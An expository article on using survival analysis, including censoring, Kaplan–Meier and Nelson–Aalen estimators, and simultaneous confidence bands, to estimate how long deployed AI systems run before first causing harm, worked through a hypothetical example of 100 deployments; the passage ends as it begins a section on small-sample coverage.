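# Confidence bands for the time until a deployed AI system first causes harm

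## First harm as a time-to-event question

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long an event takes to happen when some of the units under observation have not yet had it. Its first subject was human mortality. John Graunt presented a life table in 1662, and early actuaries' methods dominated the field until well after the Second World War (Aalen, Andersen and colleagues, 2010, *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis*). Medical researchers now use it to study relapse after treatment, and engineers use it to study machine breakdowns. The result is usually a curve showing the share of units still free of the event at each time. A confidence band is a pair of curves, one above the estimate and one below, that shows how far off the estimate could be. The same tools apply when the units are deployed AI systems and the event is the first harm each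 one causes.

Once a system has run for some months in many places, an insurer or a prospective customer tends to ask how long it will be until the first harm. By then, the operator knows of a few harms, but most customers have had none and some have already stopped using the system. Dividing the number of harms by the number of customers does not answer the question, because it ignores how long each customer ran the system. Before estimating the time, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, which clock measures the wait, and what one unit is.

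### Harm, clock and unit

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) holds that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. The envelope covers the intended users, the inputs, the tools the system relies on and the hostile conditions it may meet. Evidence counts only while those conditions stay materially the same. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) had earlier named failure, time and environment as the key elements in defining reliability, all of which are missing from the claim "the system is 99% safe".

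The European Union's AI Act provides one possible definition of harm. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of Union-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Two people can still disagree over whether a loss was serious or whether the system led to it indirectly, and a biased hiring tool may infringe rights over months with no obvious first day. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) recommend an end-point that nobody can misclassify, so they prefer death from any cause to death from one particular cause.

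Safety data from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, show how much the definition of harm matters. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Per million miles, Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any reported injury, 0.29 with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, and 0.01 with a serious injury or death. If those rates were constant, the average distance to a first crash would be about 1.5 million miles for "any injury" and roughly 100 million miles for "serious injury or worse", for the same cars on the same roads over the same period. The counts also include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they measure involvement in harm, which is broader than harm the car caused. None of these definitions is wrong, but the analyst has to fix one before seeing the records, because choosing afterwards makes it possible to move the first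 harm to almost any date.

Time to first harm should be measured by exposure, meaning the amount of use in which harm could occur. Calendar days are easy to record and suit questions about dates, but an organisation that runs ten sessions a day accumulates much less risk in a month than one that runs ten thousand. Hong and colleagues suggest use cycles for whole AI systems, the number of calls for an algorithm inside a larger product, and miles for vehicles. For software agents, Pan and colleagues add task-hours and tool calls.

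Their reanalysis of Californian road tests shows how event counts can mislead when they ignore distance driven. The event is a disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and its competitor Zoox had 58, so Waymo looks about four times worse on raw counts. But Waymo had only 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, while Zoox had 0.593, roughly seven times Waymo's rate.

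The choice of clock also affects how the risk changes over time. If an organisation's use of a system doubles every quarter while the risk per session stays flat, the risk per month climbs steeply. An analyst who works in months would then be right to report a rising risk, even though each session is no more dangerous than before.

Whichever clock is used, it starts at zero for each unit separately. Clark and colleagues give the example of ovarian cancer patients who were diagnosed on different calendar dates. The analyst measures each patient's time from their own diagnosis. In the same way, a system that went live in March and first caused harm in September has a first-harm time of six months, as does one that went live in June and first caused harm in December.

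The unit here is a deployment, meaning one organisation running an AI system, with its own start date. This is close to the AI Act's "deployer", a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority other than for personal, non-professional purposes. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller unit, a single prompt. It measures time in generated responses and defines harm as the first response that an automated audit labels unsafe. If each response is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others, the average wait is 1/p responses, and estimating the time to the first unsafe response amounts to estimating p. If the attempts depend on one another, as when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, there is no single p to estimate, but the time to the first unsafe response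 is still well defined.

A definition of the unit also needs a rule for upgrades. Pan and colleagues point out that a change of model, prompt, policy or tool can invalidate evidence from the previous configuration. If every new model version starts a new deployment, each unit is more uniform, but a vendor that replaces its model every four months will never accumulate a full year of observation on any of them. If a deployment continues through upgrades, follow-up is longer, and the resulting curve describes the organisation's experience with a changing product. The better choice depends on who will use the curve. An insurer who covers the customer for a year probably wants deployments to continue through upgrades.

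### Why one system is not enough

Observing one system once yields at most one first-harm time. Suppose the system causes its first harm after seven months. Even assuming that the monthly risk is constant, a 95% confidence interval for the average time to first harm runs from just under two months to about 23 years. Without that assumption, we can infer almost nothing about the distribution, because one observation gives no information about how much first-harm times vary.

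A clean record is hardly more informative. If one system runs for twelve months without causing harm, we can rule out, at the 95% level, only that fewer than one in twenty such systems would do the same. Even if nine in ten deployments of a product harmed somebody within a year, a single deployment would still have a one in ten chance of a clean record.

Continuing to watch the same system after its first harm doesn't help much either. The operator will normally respond to the harm, and Pan and colleagues class retraining, a revised policy or a tightened permission as repairs. The time to the second harm therefore describes a different system. Answering the question requires a population of deployments similar enough for one curve to describe them all, with each contributing its own time to first harm.

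### The survival curve and the hazard

Let T be the time from the start of a deployment to its first harm. The survival curve gives the probability that a deployment has caused no harm by time t, and the failure curve gives the probability that the first harm has occurred:

S(t) = P(T > t)

F(t) = 1 − S(t)

The hazard is the rate at which first harms arrive among deployments that have had none so far. Aalen and colleagues write it as a limit over ever shorter intervals Δ:

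h(t) = lim (Δ → 0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ

The condition after the vertical bar distinguishes the hazard from a simple count over time. Harms may become rarer in month eleven merely because few deployments are left to cause them, and the hazard corrects for that. A survival curve can only fall or stay level, but a hazard can take almost any shape. It may be high at first, while an organisation is discovering what its new system gets wrong, or rise as staff stop checking the output.

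A hazard that varies freely over time is hard to estimate at any one moment. Its running total is much easier. The cumulative hazard is

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

and for a continuous curve it determines the survival curve through S(t) = exp(−H(t)). Clark and colleagues offer an interpretation: H(t) is the number of events one would expect per unit by time t if the event could repeat. A cumulative hazard of 0.06 at ten months corresponds to six harms per hundred deployments over ten months, if each deployment carried on after a harm as though nothing had happened. When harm is rare, H(t) and F(t) are almost equal, and for small values either can serve as a rough guide to the other.

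### Deployments that stop before any harm

Most deployments do not run until they cause harm, so these definitions are not enough. Clark and colleagues list the ways a patient's record can end before the event is observed, and each has a counterpart here. The study may close while the deployment is still running harm-free, the analyst may lose contact with the organisation, or something else, such as a cancelled contract, may end the deployment. In each case the first-harm time is right-censored, meaning that the analyst knows only that it is longer than the time observed.

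Each deployment then has two possible times, the time T of its first harm and the time C at which observation would stop, and the analyst sees whichever comes first. Lin, Rempala and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous confidence bands for cumulative hazard via exchangeable bootstrap and box calibration*, write the data for one unit as a pair:

Z = min(T, C), and δ = 1 if T ≤ C, otherwise 0

The record (7, 1) means a first harm at seven months, and (7, 0) means seven months of observation with no harm. The second record is incomplete, but it still provides seven months in which harm could have happened and did not. The standard methods assume independent censoring, meaning that deployments that leave observation face the same later risk as those that stay. They also assume that the harm indicator δ is correct. If a deployment caused harm in month five and nobody reported it, its record is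 false, not just incomplete.

### Two estimators, worked by hand

In a hypothetical example used throughout, 100 organisations deploy the same AI system, and an analyst follows each deployment for up to 12 months from its start date. Four deployments cause a first harm, one each at months 2, 4, 7 and 10. Just before those months, 100, 90, 70 and 40 deployments are at risk, meaning still under observation and harm-free. The 39 that remain after the month-10 harm run without harm until month 12, when follow-up ends. The other 57 deployments end early with no harm: 9 between months 2 and 4, 19 between months 4 and 7, and 29 between months 7 and 10.

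Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard estimator of the survival curve in 1958. It rests on the observation that getting through ten months without harm means getting through the first two, then the next two, and so on. Each of those steps has its own probability, and the probabilities multiply. If dⱼ deployments have their first harm at time tⱼ and nⱼ are at risk just before it, then

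estimated S(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ), over all harm times tⱼ ≤ t

The estimate of the cumulative hazard adds the same fractions where Kaplan and Meier's estimator multiplies their complements:

estimated H(t) = ∑ dⱼ / nⱼ, over all harm times tⱼ ≤ t

This is the Nelson–Aalen estimator. Wayne Nelson proposed it in 1969 as a graphical tool for engineers, and Odd Aalen arrived at it independently in his 1972 master's thesis. In Aalen and colleagues' explanation, harms occur across the whole group at a rate equal to the hazard times the number of deployments at risk. Dividing each harm by the number at risk therefore estimates an increment of the cumulative hazard, and the increments add up to an estimate of H(t). When harms occur one at a time, each increment is one over the number at risk.

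| Month of harm | At risk just before | Chance of passing this month | Estimated S | Added hazard | Estimated H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 99/100 = 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 90 | 89/90 = 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.0111 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 70 | 69/70 = 0.986 | 0.965 | 0.0143 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 40 | 39/40 = 0.975 | 0.941 | 0.0250 | 0.060 |

The estimates are S(10) = 0.941 and H(10) = 0.060, so a deployment has an estimated 5.9% probability of causing its first harm within ten months. Computing exp(−H) from the cumulative hazard also gives 0.941 to three decimals. The Kaplan–Meier estimate and exp(−H) generally differ slightly, because the first is a product over separate jumps and the second assumes a smooth curve, but the difference is negligible with so few harms.

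The table does not list censored deployments as events, so they affect the estimate only through the number at risk. Each one counts for as long as it was observed, so an organisation that left in month 5 is in the denominators for months 2 and 4 but not in those for months 7 and 10. The estimate changes only when a harm occurs, which makes the curve a step function. It is flat from month 10 to month 12 and ends there because no deployment was observed for longer.

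This also limits what the analyst can tell the insurer. Someone who asks "How long until the first harm?" seems to want an average or a median, but these data provide neither. The median would be the time at which the curve reaches 0.5, and after a year the curve has fallen only to 0.941. The analyst can instead give the probability of a first harm by a given date, which is about 6% within ten months on this definition of harm.

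### What goes wrong without the censored deployments

*DeepSurv*, which applies neural networks to medical survival data, notes that standard regression methods treat incomplete (right-censored) records as a kind of missing data, and that discarding them can bias a model. In the example, keeping only the deployments with a known first-harm time leaves four, with an average of 5.75 months. An analyst would then report that first harm occurs after about six months, even though 96 of the 100 deployments caused no harm while under observation.

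A milder version drops only the 57 deployments that ended early and keeps the 39 that completed the year. This gives 4 harms in 43 deployments, or 9.3%, against the Kaplan–Meier figure of 5.9%. The estimate is too high because a trial planned for five months, for example, stays in the sample if it causes harm in month 2 but is dropped if it causes none.

Counting the ended deployments as permanently safe produces the opposite error. All 100 stay in the denominator, which gives 4 in 100, or 4.0%. This is probably the most common mistake, since "four of our hundred customers have had an incident" is true. But reading it as the probability of harm within ten months is wrong, because that treats an organisation that left in month 3 as if it had run safely for ten months. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 5.9% is higher because it allows for about two more harms that the 57 ended deployments would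 have caused by month 10 had they all kept going. This allowance depends on the assumption of independent censoring.

Treating every early ending as a failure underestimates survival, as the appendix to *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) notes. Here it would count 61 of the 100 deployments as failures and greatly underestimate survival.

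| Treatment of deployments without harm | Calculation | Probability of harm by month 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early endings count as harms | 61/100 | 61% |
| Early endings dropped | 4/43 | 9.3% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − 0.941 | 5.9% |
| Early endings count as permanently safe | 4/100 | 4.0% |

The size of these errors depends on how many deployments end early, which may be unrelated to how dangerous the system is. Two vendors whose systems have identical hazards will show different raw proportions if one sells three-month trials and the other sells annual contracts. Clark and colleagues illustrate a related point with a lung cancer trial in which 81.4% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69.2% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. Those percentages leave out how long the remissions lasted. Median relapse-free time, estimated from the survival curves, was 232 days with radiotherapy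 alone and 402 days with the combination.

Even the correct calculation rests on four events with unequal weight. The harm at month 10 occurred when only 40 deployments remained at risk, so it contributes 0.025 of the total cumulative hazard of 0.060. If that organisation had reached the end of the study without harm, S(10) would be 0.965, and the estimated probability of a first harm within ten months would fall from 5.9% to 3.5%.

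## What a simultaneous band promises and how it is built

Because so few harms determine the estimate, the insurer also needs to know how far the estimated curve could be from the true one. Most statistical software draws a shaded region around the Kaplan–Meier curve, usually by joining the ends of separate 95% intervals, one for each date. A region built this way contains the whole true curve much less than 95% of the time.

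### Coverage at one date and over a range of dates

Let L(t) and U(t) be the lower and upper limits that an analyst computes from the data. Chen, Tracy and Uno (2021), in *OptBand*, distinguish two definitions of coverage. Pointwise intervals have 95% coverage if, at each time t taken by itself,

P(L(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ U(t)) = 0.95

A simultaneous band has 95% coverage over the range from t₁ to t₂ if

P(L(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ U(t) for every t from t₁ to t₂) ≥ 0.95

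In both definitions the true curve stays fixed and the limits vary from sample to sample. Under the first definition, the limits miss the true curve in 5% of samples at each date, but not necessarily in the same samples at every date. One sample's limits may miss only at month 3 and another's only at month 9, and both samples count as failures for the whole curve.

The chance that 95% intervals at two dates both cover the true survival curve is less than 95%, unless the second always covers when the first does. Twelve independent monthly intervals would all cover only 54% of the time. Estimates along one survival curve are not independent, since the estimate at month 9 includes everything that happened up to month 3, so joint coverage falls less than it would under independence, but the drop is still large.

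Sachs, Brand and Gabriel (2022), in *Confidence bands in survival analysis*, compare pointwise intervals with a simultaneous band using 200 patients drawn at random from a colon cancer trial. At five years, the estimated survival probability is 0.507, with a standard error of 0.036. The pointwise interval runs from 0.44 to 0.58, and the simultaneous band from 0.41 to 0.60. At two and a half years, the pointwise interval runs from 0.59 to 0.72, and the band from 0.56 to 0.74. The band is more than a third wider at both times.

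Nobody knows the true curve for those patients, so the example cannot show how often either method works. Sachs and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 samples of 200 units from a known exponential curve. The pointwise 95% limits enclosed the curve over the whole range from 0 to 5 in only 38.8% of samples. Part of that shortfall arises because, on average, fewer than one of the 200 units is still under observation at time 5, where the usual intervals are unreliable even for a single date. *Confidence bands for survival curves under the proportional hazards model* (Lin, Fleming and Wei, 1994) left out the two ends of the curve and found joint coverage of about 60%. That figure is probably a fairer measure of the effect of reading many dates at once, and it is still far below 95%.

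### One date fixed in advance, or the worst point of a curve

If an insurer's policy runs for exactly ten months, the contract fixes the date of interest before anyone sees the data. A pointwise interval at month 10 is the right tool, and a simultaneous band would be needlessly wide. *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) finds that simultaneous bands were conservative at individual dates in simulations of Kaplan–Meier curves.

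A safety officer who scans the curve for the month that looks worst needs a simultaneous band, because the search covers every month. A customer who suspects that the vendor chose the most flattering date to advertise needs one too. Musta and Patilea (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for conditional hazard and survival functions with streaming data*, add questions about shape, such as when the hazard peaks or whether the curves for two groups cross. Pointwise limits cannot settle these questions, because the answers depend on several dates together.

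A band gives simultaneous coverage across deployment ages, but only for one analysis of one data set. The coverage guarantee does not hold if an analyst recomputes the band every week and stops when the result looks good. In Musta and Patilea's simulations, a band designed for a single analysis failed in about half of the data streams when the analyst inspected it repeatedly. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) constructs bands that hold at every look and every point, but these bands are wider. The bands below assume one analysis on a date that does not depend on the results.

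### Why the error behaves like Brownian motion

The standard bands all start from the Nelson–Aalen estimate of the cumulative hazard. Consider a very short interval of length dt in which Y(t) deployments are at risk. The expected number of first harms is Y(t)h(t)dt, and the actual number differs from it by some random amount. Cui (2022), in *From Risk Sets to Martingales*, writes this as

dN(t) = Y(t)h(t)dt + dM(t)

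Here N(t) counts the harms so far and M(t) adds up the surprises, meaning the differences between actual and expected harms. M is a martingale, a process whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened up to now. Dividing by Y(t) and adding up over time turns the left side into the Nelson–Aalen estimate and the first term on the right into the true cumulative hazard. What remains is the error:

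estimated H(t) − H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ dM(u) / Y(u)

So the error at month 10 is the error at month 7 plus whatever surprises came in between, each divided by the number at risk at that moment. The variance of a surprise is about equal to the expected number of harms, Y(t)h(t)dt. Dividing the surprise by Y(t) divides its variance by Y(t)², so each short interval adds h(t)dt/Y(t) to the variance of the error. The analyst estimates the total from the observed harms:

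v(t) = ∑ dⱼ / nⱼ², over all harm times tⱼ ≤ t

The standard error of the estimated cumulative hazard, se(t), is the square root of v(t). In the running example of 100 deployments and four harms, it grows as follows.

| Month of harm | At risk just before | Estimated H | Added variance | v(t) | se(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.000100 | 0.000100 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 90 | 0.021 | 0.000123 | 0.000223 | 0.0149 |
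| 7 | 70 | 0.035 | 0.000204 | 0.000428 | 0.0207 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.060 | 0.000625 | 0.001053 | 0.0324 |

The harm at month 10 contributes 59% of the total variance.

When there are many harms and each adds only a little, the error is a sum of many small deviations from expectation, each with mean zero. A central limit theorem for martingales then implies that the error behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate stretches of time are independent and normally distributed, with variance equal to the length of the stretch. Time on this path is measured by the error's accumulated variance, and calendar time matters only through it. In the example, the accumulated variance hardly grows in the first months and then jumps at month 10.

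Because of this limit, bands can be built without knowing the shape of the hazard. Whether the risk rises, falls or stays level, the error follows the same kind of random path, and only the time scale differs. Long-established mathematical results describe how far such a path is likely to stray from zero. *Confidence Bands for the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve Estimate* (Gillespie and Fisher, 1979) uses those results to draw bands with straight-line boundaries around the transformed path. The limit requires a large sample, and four harms are far too few, so the numbers below only illustrate the formulas and should not be relied on as they stand.

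### A band of constant width

The simplest band has the same width everywhere on the cumulative hazard scale. It extends x standard errors above and below the estimate, using the standard error at the end of the range, t₂. Divided by that standard error, the estimation error behaves approximately like a Brownian path, with time measured by the error's variance as a fraction of its variance at t₂. For a 95% band, x is the value that a Brownian path has a 5% chance of exceeding, in either direction, between time 0 and time 1.

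A path that reaches height x is equally likely to finish above or below it. The chance of ever reaching x is therefore twice the chance of finishing above x, which is 1 − Φ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Counting both directions doubles the chance again, and paths that reach both x and −x are too rare to matter:

4(1 − Φ(x)) = 0.05, so x = 2.241

An ordinary 95% interval solves 2(1 − Φ(x)) = 0.05 and gets 1.96. At the end of the range, covering the whole curve therefore costs only 14% in width. The band is

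estimated H(t) ± 2.241 · se(t₂), for 0 ≤ t ≤ t₂

and taking exp(−H) of each limit turns it into a band for the survival curve.

In the example, t₂ is month 10 and the half-width is 2.241 × 0.0324 = 0.073. The upper limit for H(10) is 0.060 + 0.073 = 0.133, so the lower limit for S(10) is exp(−0.133) = 0.875. The upper limit for the share of deployments that cause a first harm within ten months is therefore 12.5%, compared with 11.7% from the pointwise interval on the same scale. The lower limit for H(10) is negative, so the analyst replaces it with zero. Zero would be consistent with a system that never causes harm, although four deployments have already caused harm. This suggests that a symmetric band is poorly suited to rare harms.

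Dudek, Goćwin and Leśkow (2008) point out in *Simultaneous confidence bands for the integrated hazard function* that a band can also test a proposed curve. The analyst rejects any curve that leaves the band at any time. Suppose a competitor alleges that the system has a constant hazard of 2% a month. The line H(t) = 0.02t crosses the upper limit before month 5, so the analyst rejects it at the 5% level. The line for a constant hazard of 1% a month stays inside the band throughout.

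This band performs worst in the early months. At time zero the estimated cumulative hazard is 0, but the upper limit is already 0.073, which corresponds to F = 0.07. The band therefore cannot exclude the possibility that 5% of deployments cause harm on their first day, even though the data can. None of the 100 deployments caused harm for almost two months, and if 5% of deployments caused harm on day one, the chance of seeing no harm that day would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

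The information is lost because the band has the same width at every month. Its half-width of 0.073 is 2.2 standard errors at month 10, 3.5 at month 7 and 7.3 at month 2. Nearly all of the permitted 5% error therefore falls at the end of the range, where the estimate is least certain, and the band is much wider than necessary in the early months. This may be acceptable to an insurer who cares mainly about the end of the policy, but a hospital would learn almost nothing about how closely to supervise a new system in its first weeks.

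### Bands that change width

Hall and Wellner (1980), in *Confidence bands for a survival curve from censored data*, let the width grow with the variance. They divide the error by 1 + n·v(t), where n is the number of deployments at the start. This turns the Brownian motion into a Brownian bridge, a path that has to return to zero at the end of a range from 0 to 1. A time t then sits at the position

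x(t) = n·v(t) / (1 + n·v(t))

and the band is

estimated H(t) ± k · (1 + n·v(t)) / √n

where k is the value that the bridge's largest deviation exceeds with probability 5%. On the survival scale, the analyst multiplies the half-width by the estimated S(t). Without censoring, 1 + n·v(t) is about 1/S(t), so the two factors cancel and the band has constant width on the survival scale. That special case is the Kolmogorov band, which is much older.

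The multiplier k depends on how much of the bridge the data cover. It is 1.358 for the full range. In the running example, x(t) goes only from 0 to 0.095 because so few deployments have caused harm, and k is about 0.67. The half-width is then 0.067 at time zero and 0.074 at month 10, almost the same as for the fixed-width band. Using the full-range value from a table would make the band about twice as wide as necessary. With either multiplier, the Hall–Wellner band is little help with early harm, because its half-width at time zero is k/√n rather than zero.

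Nair, in *Confidence bands for survival functions with censored data* (1984), keeps the shape of the pointwise intervals and replaces 1.96 by a larger number:

estimated H(t) ± e · se(t)

The equal-precision band has a half-width of e standard errors at every date, so it is narrow wherever the estimate is precise, including in the early months. It cannot start at time zero, because a Brownian path fluctuates without limit relative to its own standard error near the origin, so e would have to be infinite. SAS's *The LIFETEST Procedure*, the manual for a widely used survival program, lets the Hall–Wellner band start at zero but the equal-precision band no earlier than the first event. The value of e depends on how much the variance grows between the two ends of the range. For months 2 to 10 in the example, the Miller and Siegmund approximation that SAS uses gives about 2.85.

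Lin, Fleming and Wei compared the two shapes on a model of survival with a chronic liver disease. The equal-precision multiplier was 2.88 on a restricted range and 3.02 on the full range, which made the band about 50% wider than the pointwise limits. The Hall–Wellner band was narrower in the middle of the data and wider at both ends, where position is measured by x(t). This measure matters for rare harms. Following Nair's advice, Lin, Fleming and Wei used the equal-precision band only where x(t) is at least 0.05 or 0.1. In the running example, x(t) is 0.041 after the month-7 harm and passes 0.05 only at month 10. Even the lower limit therefore rules out the equal-precision band before month 10, where it should have been narrower than the Hall–Wellner band.

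### The log transformation and the optimised band

All of these bands can stray into impossible values, such as a negative cumulative hazard or a survival probability above 1. The usual remedy is to build the band for log H(t) and convert back. The equal-precision band becomes

estimated H(t) · exp(± e · se(t) / estimated H(t))

Both limits are now positive, and the upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower one, as it should be when the estimate is based on only a few events. Lin, Fleming and Wei recommend the transformation for both band shapes. Sachs and colleagues prefer bands based on the likelihood ratio, which stay between 0 and 1 by construction, but found no standard software for them. Their second choice is an equal-precision band with a log or similar transformation.

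The log transformation causes problems at the start of the curve, because log H(t) is undefined at time zero. In their 2026 paper on cumulative hazards, Lin and colleagues analyse 79 men with melanoma, of whom 29 died of the disease. They draw the log-transformed Hall–Wellner band only from the end of the first year, and its upper limit is unstable until the end of the second year.

Chen and colleagues choose the shape that approximately minimises the band's expected area among all bands with 95% coverage. The half-width is again a multiple of se(t), but the multiple falls as the variance grows. In the running example, it goes from about 3.4 at month 2 to 2.5 at month 10. The band therefore lies between the equal-precision and fixed-width shapes, and is less precise early and more precise later than the equal-precision band.

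In simulations with 100 uncensored units, Chen and colleagues compared the bands' areas over the range from 0.05 to 0.95 on Nair's scale. The optimised band had 85% of the Hall–Wellner band's area, and the equal-precision band had 90%. When the range stopped at 0.8, the figures were 96% and 101%, so most of the gain comes from the tail. For small samples with very heavy censoring, Chen and colleagues recommend Cui and Hannig's fiducial band instead. First-harm data are closest to this case, since 96 of the 100 records in the example are censored.

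The table gives the upper limit for the failure curve F(t) under each method. The last three bands start at month 2 and do not follow Nair's advice about the range.

| Method | Time zero | Month 2 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise intervals, for comparison | – | 2.9% | 11.7% |
| Fixed width | 7.0% | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Hall–Wellner | 6.5% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| Optimised | – | 4.3% | 13.2% |
| Equal precision | – | 3.8% | 14.2% |
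| Equal precision, log scale | – | 15.9% | 24.4% |

On the untransformed scale, the equal-precision band is looser by less than two percentage points at month 10 but halves the upper limit at month 2. Since a failure curve never falls, the 3.8% limit at month 2 also applies to every earlier day. With this band, the analyst could tell the hospital that fewer than 5% of deployments cause harm in the first two months.

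The 3.8% limit is too low. One of the 100 deployments had caused harm by month 2, and an exact binomial 95% interval for that single date reaches 5.4%. A simultaneous band ought to be wider than a pointwise interval, but this one is narrower because the normal approximation assumes symmetric error, which is wrong for a count of one. The log scale overcorrects and gives 15.9%. Its limit at month 4 is 14.7%, and the analyst can use that lower figure for earlier dates too, because the true curve cannot fall.

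At month 10, two standard methods give upper limits of 12.5% and 24.4% from the same data at the same nominal confidence. With hundreds of harms, the methods would nearly agree. An analyst who chose the method after seeing the records could halve or double the reported risk, so the analyst has to choose the band, the scale and the range beforehand, along with the definition of harm.

### Simulating the multiplier

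Tables and approximations for k and e exist because, for a single curve, the error turns into a Brownian bridge. Often the error does not take this form, for example when a vendor wants a curve for one type of customer, such as a small clinic with no technical staff, estimated from a regression model on all customers. The model is usually a Cox model, in which each characteristic multiplies the hazard by a constant. The error then includes the uncertainty in those constants, so its movements over separate stretches of time are no longer independent, and no table applies.

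Lin, Fleming and Wei solve this by simulation. Bluhmki, Dobler and colleagues (2016), in *The Wild Bootstrap for Multivariate Nelson-Aalen Estimators*, trace the idea to Wu's 1986 work on regression, cite a 1993 paper by Lin, Wei and Ying as a later use, and extend it to processes in which a unit can have many events. The unknown part of the error is the martingale M, whose increments have mean zero and a variance that matches the expected number of events. The analyst can imitate these increments by multiplying each observed event by an independent random number G with mean 0 and variance 1, usually standard normal, which is why the method is called the multiplier bootstrap.

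For the running example the steps are short:

1. Draw four independent standard normal numbers, G₁ to G₄, one for each harm.
2. Compute a simulated error path. It equals G₁/100 from month 2, G₁/100 + G₂/90 from month 4, and so on, adding G₃/70 at month 7 and G₄/40 at month 10.
3. Record the largest absolute value along the path. For a Hall–Wellner or equal-precision band, first divide each value by the shape of that band, which is (1 + n·v(t))/√n or se(t).
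4. Repeat several thousand times with the data held fixed, and take the value that 5% of the paths exceed.

Each step of the simulated path has variance 1/nⱼ², as in the variance table, so the simulated paths accumulate variance at the right rate. The method does not require refitting the model, and the same draws work for any shape of band. The more familiar bootstrap redraws whole deployments with replacement and recomputes the curve each time. It also avoids tables, but Lin, Fleming and Wei noted in 1994 that it was unclear how to justify it for the Cox model.

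With only four harms, the simulation gives a half-width of about 0.064 for the constant-width band, compared with 0.073 from the Brownian formula. The pointwise half-width at month 10 is also 0.064, so covering the whole curve adds almost no width. This happens because the simulated path can move at only four dates and the last step dominates. The simulation also misses the gaps that open between harms, when the true cumulative hazard rises but the estimate stays flat. Lin and colleagues' box calibration corrects for this problem and belongs with the small-sample behaviour of bands.

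### Reading quantiles from a band

A quantile answers a version of the insurer's original question, how long it will be until the first harm. The 5% point, for example, is the time by which 5% of deployments have caused their first harm. An analyst can find bounds for a quantile by reading the band horizontally instead of vertically. The lower bound for the p-quantile is the first time at which the upper limit for F reaches p, and the upper bound is the first time at which the lower limit reaches p. If the true curve lies inside the band, it reaches each level p between that level's two bounds. As Musta and Patilea note, one band therefore gives intervals for all quantiles, and the 95% confidence level applies to the whole set. The analyst can look up the 5%, 8% and 10% points without further correction.

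The fixed-width band's upper limit for F is 7.0% until month 2, then 7.9% until month 4, 9.0% until month 7 and 10.2% until month 10.

| Quantile of first-harm time | Lower bound from the fixed-width band |
|---|---|
| 5% point | time zero |
| 8% point | month 4 |
| 10% point | month 7 |
| 12% point | month 10 |

None of these quantiles has an upper bound, because the lower limit for F is zero throughout. The band gives no information about the 5% point, which is the most natural one to ask about.

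Bounds on quantiles are wide wherever the failure curve F is flat, whichever method the analyst uses to construct them. Cui explains that a vertical error in the curve becomes a horizontal error in the quantile, which is larger when the curve is flatter. In the example, F rises by about 0.6 percentage points a month, so an error of one percentage point in F moves a quantile by roughly 1.7 months. A safer system has a flatter curve, which makes the time to a given share of harms harder to estimate precisely.

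For a single quantile fixed in advance, the method of Brookmeyer and Crowley inverts pointwise intervals in the same way and gives somewhat tighter bounds. Its coverage guarantee applies only to that quantile, just as the guarantee for the pointwise interval at month 10 applies only to that month.

### A band for the curve and a bound for one deployment

A confidence band describes uncertainty about the curve, which is a property of the population of deployments. The band narrows with more data, and with unlimited data it would have no width. A customer about to install the system may read "no more than 12.5% by month 10" and want to know when its own first harm will come, but it cannot use the band to predict that.

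If the analyst knew that the hazard was exactly 0.006 a month, the band would have no width, but the time to first harm would still vary between deployments. One in twenty would cause its first harm within about eight and a half months, and half would take more than nine and a half years. More data about other organisations would not remove this variation.

The customer needs a prediction bound, which is a time B, computed from the data, such that the new deployment gets at least as far as B without harm with a stated probability:

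P(T_new ≥ B) ≥ 0.90, for example

The probability covers the randomness in both the sample used to compute B and the outcome of the new deployment. Davidov and colleagues compute bounds of this type for individual prompts.

A band can supply a cautious prediction bound. The fixed-width band puts the 10% point no earlier than month 7. A new customer's deployment causes harm before then only if the band has missed the true curve, which has a probability of at most 5%, or if the band is right and the deployment is among the at most 10% that cause harm that early. These probabilities add up to at most 15%, so the deployment has at least an 85% probability of reaching month 7 without causing harm, provided that the customer resembles the earlier ones and the band really has its nominal coverage.

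A new deployment that causes harm on its third day does not contradict the band, which allows up to 7% of deployments to have caused harm by then. It would be much harder to reconcile the band with three or more of the next ten deployments causing harm in their first month, since the chance of that is about 3% even at the band's upper limit.

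## How bands behave when harms are few

The interpretations of bands so far rely on a nominal 95% band enclosing the true curve in 95% of samples. For the standard bands, this coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of many harms, and in simulations it falls well below 95% when harms are few.

### Coverage in small samples

In their 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues measured the shortfall by simulating event times from constant, falling and rising hazards, and from one that quadruples partway through. They used samples of 15 to 500 units and censored about 20% or 50% of the units. For each combination they drew 100,000 samples and counted how often each band enclosed the true cumulative hazard between time 0 and time 1, where 1 is the average time to the event.

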